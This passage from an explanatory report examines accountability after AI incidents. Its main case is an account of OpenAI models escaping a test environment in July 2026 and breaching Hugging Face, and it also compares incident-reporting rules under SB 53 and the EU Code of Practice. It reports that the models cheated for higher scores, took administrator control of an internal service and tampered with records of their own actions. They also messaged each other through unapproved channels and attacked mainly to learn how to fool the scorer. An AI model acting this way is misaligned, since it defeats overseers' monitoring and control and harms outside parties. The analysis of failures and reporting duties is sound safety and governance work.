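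When a bad habit is common, though, responsibility moves to the managers who allowed it. An employee who repeats a shortcut after coaching can also face discipline. The approach governs only how an employer treats its staff, so it doesn't reduce what the company owes its victims. There is a precedent for drawing the line in American aviation, where pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential scheme can generally avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

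The objection is stronger for executives. Osei sets the deadlines and could influence who classifies his own conduct, so Mei Tanaka's safety committee should classify it. The committee should also see how many cases fall into each category. If every case for two years has been "human error", whoever classifies them is probably being too lenient.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. It had deliberately turned off some safeguards for the test. The models got out and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The worst of the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed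 it the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

The judgement at issue was whether the test was safe to run, not whether a model was safe to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, gives the fullest explanation of what went wrong. OpenAI identified four problems in the models' behaviour: cheating to get higher scores, persisting with tasks that may have been impossible, communicating through unapproved channels and adopting one another's goals.

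OpenAI also identified failures of its own. Its monitors for models' written reasoning covered many training runs but not these evaluations. According to its later analysis, the version of the monitors in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

People had also seen warning signs. The team that noticed unauthorised communication on an improvised message board in late May also saw that a model had reached the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to the message board, but OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that models had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They closed the routes they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the 5 July incident hadn't understood that the models were communicating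 with one another or why it mattered.

At least three of the six causes seem to apply. The threat model was wrong about what the models could get past, OpenAI had a safeguard that it didn't apply, and important evidence didn't reach the people who needed it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the evidence.

OpenAI described its own fault differently in two accounts on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the shorter account, it wrote that they "should have", which is the only one of the two wordings that admits somebody fell short.

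The California Attorney General goes further, alleging in November's lawsuit that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". A fair test of that claim would give reviewers who didn't know about Hugging Face a file that ended on 7 July. They would see that models had taken over an internal service, and that another team had seen one reach the internet six weeks earlier. They would probably have kept the evaluations stopped. But the file should also include the other alerts from those weeks, because including only the signals that mattered would make the danger look more obvious than it was.

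OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas in June the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and on who can stop a test or approve resuming it. It tightened the isolation of its test environments, shut down the research model mainly responsible and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned training run.

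Responsibility remains much less clear than the technical causes. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told in May, whether the on-call staff in June had authority to stop the test, or who approved the restart on 7 July. The company could identify the roles involved without naming junior responders, which could be unfair to them. It said in August that it was still reviewing the processes and practices behind its response. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the instructions its researchers gave the models, which may have affected how aggressively the models acted.

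The outside investigation couldn't fill these gaps. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the models' behaviour but agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and fixes had worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. To find out why the evaluations resumed, investigators would also need to interview staff and read their messages.

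The lawsuit may reveal some of this. California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the state and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Litigation can force a company to produce records, but it also gives employees a reason to write less down.

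### When a developer must report an incident

Regulators can question a developer about a failure only if they know about it. California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both require incident reports, but their terms are quite different.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
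| First report | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Normally within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Explanation required | A short description and why the incident qualifies | Includes a root-cause analysis and any relevant pattern of near misses, as information becomes available |
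| Later reports | None required | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of them require actual harm. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face breach might not qualify, mainly because of the condition about catastrophe. They object that a regulator often needs a report to find out whether such conditions are met.

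A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Sixteen days later, METR and Redwood published evidence that the models had tampered with records of their own actions. The evidence strengthens the argument that the models were deceptive, but it doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. OpenAI, which had disclosed the breach voluntarily, has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

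Rivera's miss would probably trigger neither duty, because the outside tester found it before anyone was harmed. The developer would still have to update its report on Model X under the Code.

When an incident qualifies, the first report will often be due before reviewers have finished their blind grading. It should therefore describe what happened and label any explanation as provisional. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood later told Forlini that the models could already produce the answers by then, and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.
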